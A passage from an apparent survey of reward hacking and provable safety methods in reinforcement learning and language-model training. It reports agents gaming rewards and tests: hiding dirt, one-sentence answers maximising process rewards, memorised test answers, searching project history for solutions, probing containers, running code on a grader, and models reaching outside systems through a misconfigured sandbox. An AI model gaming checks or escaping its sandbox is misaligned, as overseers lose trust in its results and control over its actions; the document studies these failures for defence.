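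The first proxy stops being unhackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 under the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP, if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on returns being linear in the agent's visit counts. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other, so restricting the agent to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help.

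If the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, a nontrivial unhackable proxy does exist. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original proof had missed, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.)

Guarantees can still be useful despite these results, because most need a weaker condition than unhackability. For example, suppose the two-route robot can also stand still for a reward of 0. The short route is better than standing still with a penalty of 8, but worse with a penalty of 10. The two reward functions are therefore hackable relative to each other, even though the safe route is optimal under both. Skalse and colleagues agree that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. However, if training may stop before it reaches an optimal policy, the ranking of the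 other policies matters too.

One sign of reward hacking is that the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which both rose at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed. Good early results therefore do not show that the proxy is safe to optimise further, so a reviewer should measure the true reward independently at several points in training.

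### Proxies that work for familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, visits. A policy trained on the proxy is hacking if its true return is lower than the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journeys under human driving, but agents trained to maximise it blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely.

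The researchers prove that the true return improves by at least

(1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both improvements in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. The term χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how differently the two policies spend their time. It is 0 if they visit everything equally often, but a state where the new policy spends 10 per cent of its time and the base policy 0.1 per cent adds about 10. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1. If χ² is 1.25, the true return improves by at least 0.41. If χ² is 5, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement.

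This suggests subtracting a penalty for deviating from the base policy. The table shows the median true return over five training runs for four tasks. Returns for traffic and blood glucose are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
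| Proxy with penalty for straying | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks. However, the table reports results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, and a designer who cannot measure the true return cannot choose the strength this way. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r.

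Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound is tighter, guaranteeing an improvement of 0.5 instead of 0.41 in the example above. Neither bound covers a policy that goes where the base policy never went, because the correlation does not limit the true reward there. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy and proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as the base policy.

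### Dirt under the rug

A stronger guarantee is possible if the designer knows every way the agent can cheat. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. A robot can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, while the true reward counts only dirt in the bin. An agent trained on the proxy hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

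Osei defines a cost of 1 for each piece the robot hides and 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the run ends. Every piece that disappears from view is in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so

proxy gain = true reward + cost.

If the cost can never exceed K, the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus K in every run. For example, removing the action that hides dirt leaves a cost of at most 1, because the robot can carry only one piece. A robot that clears all four cells from view must then have delivered at least three pieces.

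Osei trained the agent with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost rather than such a cap, and the agent delivered two pieces and hid none. The paper describes this policy as free of abandoned dirt, but its own figures give a cost of 1 with no hiding, so the robot must have ended the run holding a piece. The agent also needed demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the agent trained on the proxy alone.

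The guarantee depends on measuring the cost, which requires knowing when the robot hides dirt. A designer who can measure the cost can subtract it from the proxy to get the true reward directly. The identity fails if there is a fourth way to make dirt disappear, such as pushing it off the grid.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. The approach combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to provide the evidence themselves, to a standard at least as strict as the one for critical infrastructure.

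One objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model for an open environment. A model of the two-route robot can include every way of falling, but a model of an assistant that sends emails would have to include how people respond to them. Delgrange supports the general aim but sees the same problem in current methods. Some assume fully known dynamics or an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and these assumptions "collapse" in open-ended settings. Others do not scale.

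One reply is that the model does not have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that might happen. The shield for the water tank used a model of this kind, which specified only limits on the flow. This works well where physics provides such limits. But if the model allows the recipient of an email to do anything, no email can be proved harmless. Another reply is to verify only systems with a narrow output, such as a schedule for a power grid, because its effects are easier to model. That is more realistic, but it gives up much of what makes general AI systems useful.

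The specification is open to a similar objection. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to broad human values, and that encoding those values in a reward may be intractable. A defender can answer that a specification only has to rule out certain outcomes, not rank every policy. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints. Still, listing some unacceptable outcomes is easier than describing everything people value, and a guarantee against those outcomes is worth having even if it does not cover the rest.

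As of 2026, the general version of this idea is still a research agenda. Delgrange proposes that agents learn their world models and track how reliable each part is. In the warehouse, the verifier would treat the shortcut as uncertified, even though the model predicts it is safe. When something unfamiliar happens, a language model would write a new world model as a program, and a model checker would test it and return any counterexamples.

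Parts of this already exist. Safe policy improvement, for example, accepts a new policy only if it is better under every model that fits the data. But it needs a lot of data and works mainly in small systems. Delgrange notes that researchers have extended its theorems to deep learning but have not yet produced practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions. The quadrotor results showed that proofs about neural controllers are also far from this scale.

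## Using these methods to train language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, although these models are far larger than any controller that researchers have verified. They add rewards for progress, limit unwanted behaviour and block certain actions, much as they would for a robot. Some guarantees still hold for text, but others apply to a learned score instead of the behaviour itself.

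### Text as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an MDP. The state is all the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the choice of the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added. The run ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches the length limit, and the model receives a reward only at the end. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Training a language model with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

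For plain text, the designer knows the transitions exactly, but nobody can list all the harmful texts. A shield can easily enforce a rule against one string by removing any token that would complete it, but to enforce a rule against dangerous advice it needs some way to recognise such advice. Model checking is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

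The transitions are no longer known once the model uses tools. When it runs a command or opens a web page, the result becomes part of the text and depends on files, servers and other people. The text may also leave out things that matter, such as a change another user has just made to a file. A proof that needs exact transitions or a fully observed state does not cover a tool-using agent of this kind.

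### Rewards for tokens and steps

A single reward after 1,000 tokens provides little information about which tokens were responsible for it. Chan and colleagues divide the reward among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model uses each token to compute the score. If a four-token response scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the tokens receive 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2. In three sets of experiments, this made training faster and more stable.

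The paper writes the token rewards as differences of a potential to prove that the optimal policy stays the same. This potential depends on the final score and is not zero at the end of the response, so the shaping theorem does not strictly apply. The conclusion still holds because, without discounting, the token rewards add up to the final score, so every response earns the same total as before if they replace the final reward. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic and instead divides the score among the parts of a response according to their average contributions. A better division may speed up learning, but it does not change which responses are best.

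For mathematical reasoning, developers also use process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Adding up these scores does change which responses are best, because a rambling solution with ten steps that score 0.9 each earns 9, while a correct solution with three such steps earns 2.7. The circling bicycle collected reward for progress in the same way.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that training on summed step scores collapsed almost immediately. In one example, planning steps scored well and wrong calculations scored badly, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. They instead valued each solution by its worst step, so that adding steps could not raise its value. With this change, training with process rewards matched the performance of training on checked answers after about 30 per cent as many training steps. Their best model also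 received checked answers as rewards for a tenth of the data, and averaged 53.3 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks.

However, a process reward based on the lowest step score can give a high score to a response with no mathematics, because the response has no bad steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems with this kind of reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0 per cent. The model answered every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

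A second process reward model, which estimated the chance of success after the last step, did little better. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. When the researchers rephrased solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, 43 per cent of the gain in reward disappeared, so style accounted for much of the gain. The problems were very hard for a model of this size, which may have been unable to earn a high score by solving them correctly.

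A designer can avoid changing the objective by using the step score as a potential, set to 0 at the end of the response. The added rewards then sum to the same constant for every response to a given prompt. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) offers a theorem of this kind for a bonus on the quality of reasoning. But this shaping can affect learning only if the algorithm uses the rewards of individual steps. GRPO, a popular algorithm, typically gives each response a single total reward and subtracts the average for the same prompt. The subtraction removes the constant, so correct shaping has no effect, and any bonus that affects training has changed the objective.

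The model may also learn to exploit an added reward long before it gets near the optimum. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) warns that this can happen with a bonus for varied solutions, because varied solutions are easier to produce than correct ones. The paper caps the bonus and gives it only to correct solutions.

### Limits on a learned harm score

A helpful answer to a request for poison is harmful, so a single reward has to trade helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the two separately and trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. A cost above 0 means the response is harmful. They wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but found this too hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier that they adjusted during training.

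After three rounds, the share of responses that people labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent on the researchers' test prompts. Seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harm than the multiplier. However, a limit on the average still allows individual violations. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −0.3, which meets the limit. The cost model also makes mistakes, as it correctly classified 95.6, 84.5 and 85.9 per cent of test responses as safe or unsafe in the three rounds.

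Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains the model on the rest under a stricter limit, and uses the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. It releases the model only if the bound is within the original limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The researchers prove that the probability of releasing a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most a level the designer chooses, such as 10 per cent.

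In the example above, the costs have a standard deviation of 5.1. With 100 test responses, the 90 per cent upper bound is about 0.36, so the method rejects the model. With 4,000, the bound is about −0.20, so it releases the model, even though one response in ten is still harmful.

Chittepu and colleagues observed no failures in 30 trials at the 10 per cent level, which is only just enough to support that level with 95 per cent confidence. Every model in those trials passed the test, so the trials do not show how well the test rejects unsafe models. The proof also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, but someone trying to get round the safeguards will send different ones.

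Other successors change the form of the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) replaces the constraint on the average with one on each example in supervised training. This stops safe examples from making up for harmful ones, but the method still needs a measure of harm.

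Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, works out what happens when the harm score is wrong on average. Suppose the designer limits the rate of harmful responses to ε, and the score overstates the true rate by b. If the multiplier settles between zero and its upper limit, the true rate is

ε − b.

With a limit of 10 per cent, a score that overstates the rate of harm by 3 percentage points holds the true rate at 7 per cent, and one that understates it by 3 points allows a true rate of 13 per cent. A score can have this error even if it ranks responses extremely well.

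Han trained a small model that reads images and text, with limits of 10 per cent each on harmful responses and on refusals of harmless requests. The score used to measure refusals overstated them by 16 percentage points, so meeting the limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6 per cent. The multiplier on refusals kept rising, although the model refused only about 2 per cent of harmless requests. This discouraged refusals in general, and the limit on harm had little effect.

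GRPO caused another problem because it usually divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. Suppose two responses to a harmful request have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ) × score. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when λ = 0, and 0.2 and −1.4 when λ = 3. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both pairs become 1 and −1, so raising the multiplier λ doesn't change what the model learns.

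Han corrected the scores using labelled responses and used a version of GRPO that scales the reward and the cost separately. Averaged over three training runs, the rate of harmful responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts was 8.9 per cent without limits, 7.6 per cent with limits on the uncorrected scores and 4.8 per cent with limits on the corrected ones. On attacks absent from training, the corrected version reduced the rate from 28.9 to 12.8 per cent, still above the limit of 10. The labels came from another language model, so the limit applies to harm as that model judges it. A human annotator mostly agreed with its judgements.

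These limits apply to the trained model, but people may see harmful responses during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method runs during training meets all the limits. The method starts from a model known to meet the limits with some margin. It adds the logarithm of the remaining margin to the objective, which pushes the policy away from a limit as it gets close, and keeps each update small enough not to cross a limit. In the paper's language-model experiment, the policy stayed within the limits, while a multiplier method crossed them repeatedly but came closer to the best reward.

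For a policy with 1,000 parameters and a permitted error of 0.1, the theorem requires on the order of 10²² human judgements, before constant factors, and language models have billions of parameters.

### Tests and proofs as rewards

A program can check some answers without a learned score. For coding tasks, the reward usually comes from unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Passing them guarantees correct behaviour only on those inputs.

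*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined the same features. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but hidden scores were often far lower. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorised answers.

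Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. This seems too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to make two features work together and fails also produces a gap. But the consequence is the same for a designer who relies on the visible tests.

Agents may also look for the answer instead of working it out. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, after removing the later versions of the code that contained the solutions. Nearly every model still tried to recover an answer on some tasks. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the storage beneath that history, and then the rest of the computer. Such attempts were rare on the easier tasks. Gui believes models learned this in training environments where the answer was available to find, which is plausible, but the experiment did not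 test it.

The grader also needs protection. Before running its hidden tests, *FrogNano* (2026) restores the original versions of any test files the agent has changed. In an early version of one *Incident-Arena* (2026) task, an agent managed to run its own code on the grading machine.

A proof checker is a much stricter grader than a set of tests. Lean, which mathematicians use widely, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules and accepted axioms. A proof that a sorting program works covers every possible list, not just one list as a test does, so a model gains nothing by memorising examples. Each accepted proof is guaranteed to follow from those rules and axioms, even if the model is usually wrong.

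The checker certifies only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. If the statement about the sorting program is that its output is always in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. The designer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A mathematical statement can have a similar flaw if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion then follows from them.

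If the model translates problems into the checker's language, it can earn the reward by proving something easier than the original. A person or another program has to compare the two statements, and no proof guarantees that their comparison is correct. The grader should also set the statement in advance and reject proofs that add axioms or leave gaps, since Lean lets users do both while they work.

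### Rules for tool calls

An agent can affect the world only through its tools, so a program that checks each tool call before it runs can act as a shield. The designer can write rules about anything the program can observe, such as which tools the agent calls, with what arguments, how often and in what order. For example, a rule might forbid sending email after the agent has opened the customer database. The program needs only two states to enforce this rule, one for before the agent opens the database and one for after. As with any shield, the rule then holds for every policy.

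This guarantee covers the calls but not their consequences. A rule can restrict email to a list of approved addresses, but it cannot detect whether the message is misleading. Commands are even harder to restrict, because a harmless-looking script can read the database and send its contents over the network without using the email tool. It is therefore safer to enforce such rules in the operating system, which controls access to files and the network regardless of how the script looks.

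Gui's experiment used both kinds of rule. The program that ran the agents allowed only read-only operations, and each agent worked in a disposable container with no network access. Some agents tried to get past these limits by probing the network and searching the file system, but the containers stopped them. The rules did not keep the agents from trying, so the same agents would have been a risk on an ordinary computer with passwords and other people's projects on it.

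The guarantee also depends on the container being closed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed environment to the internet. A designer can check for this particular mistake before each run by having a script inside the container try to reach an outside address.
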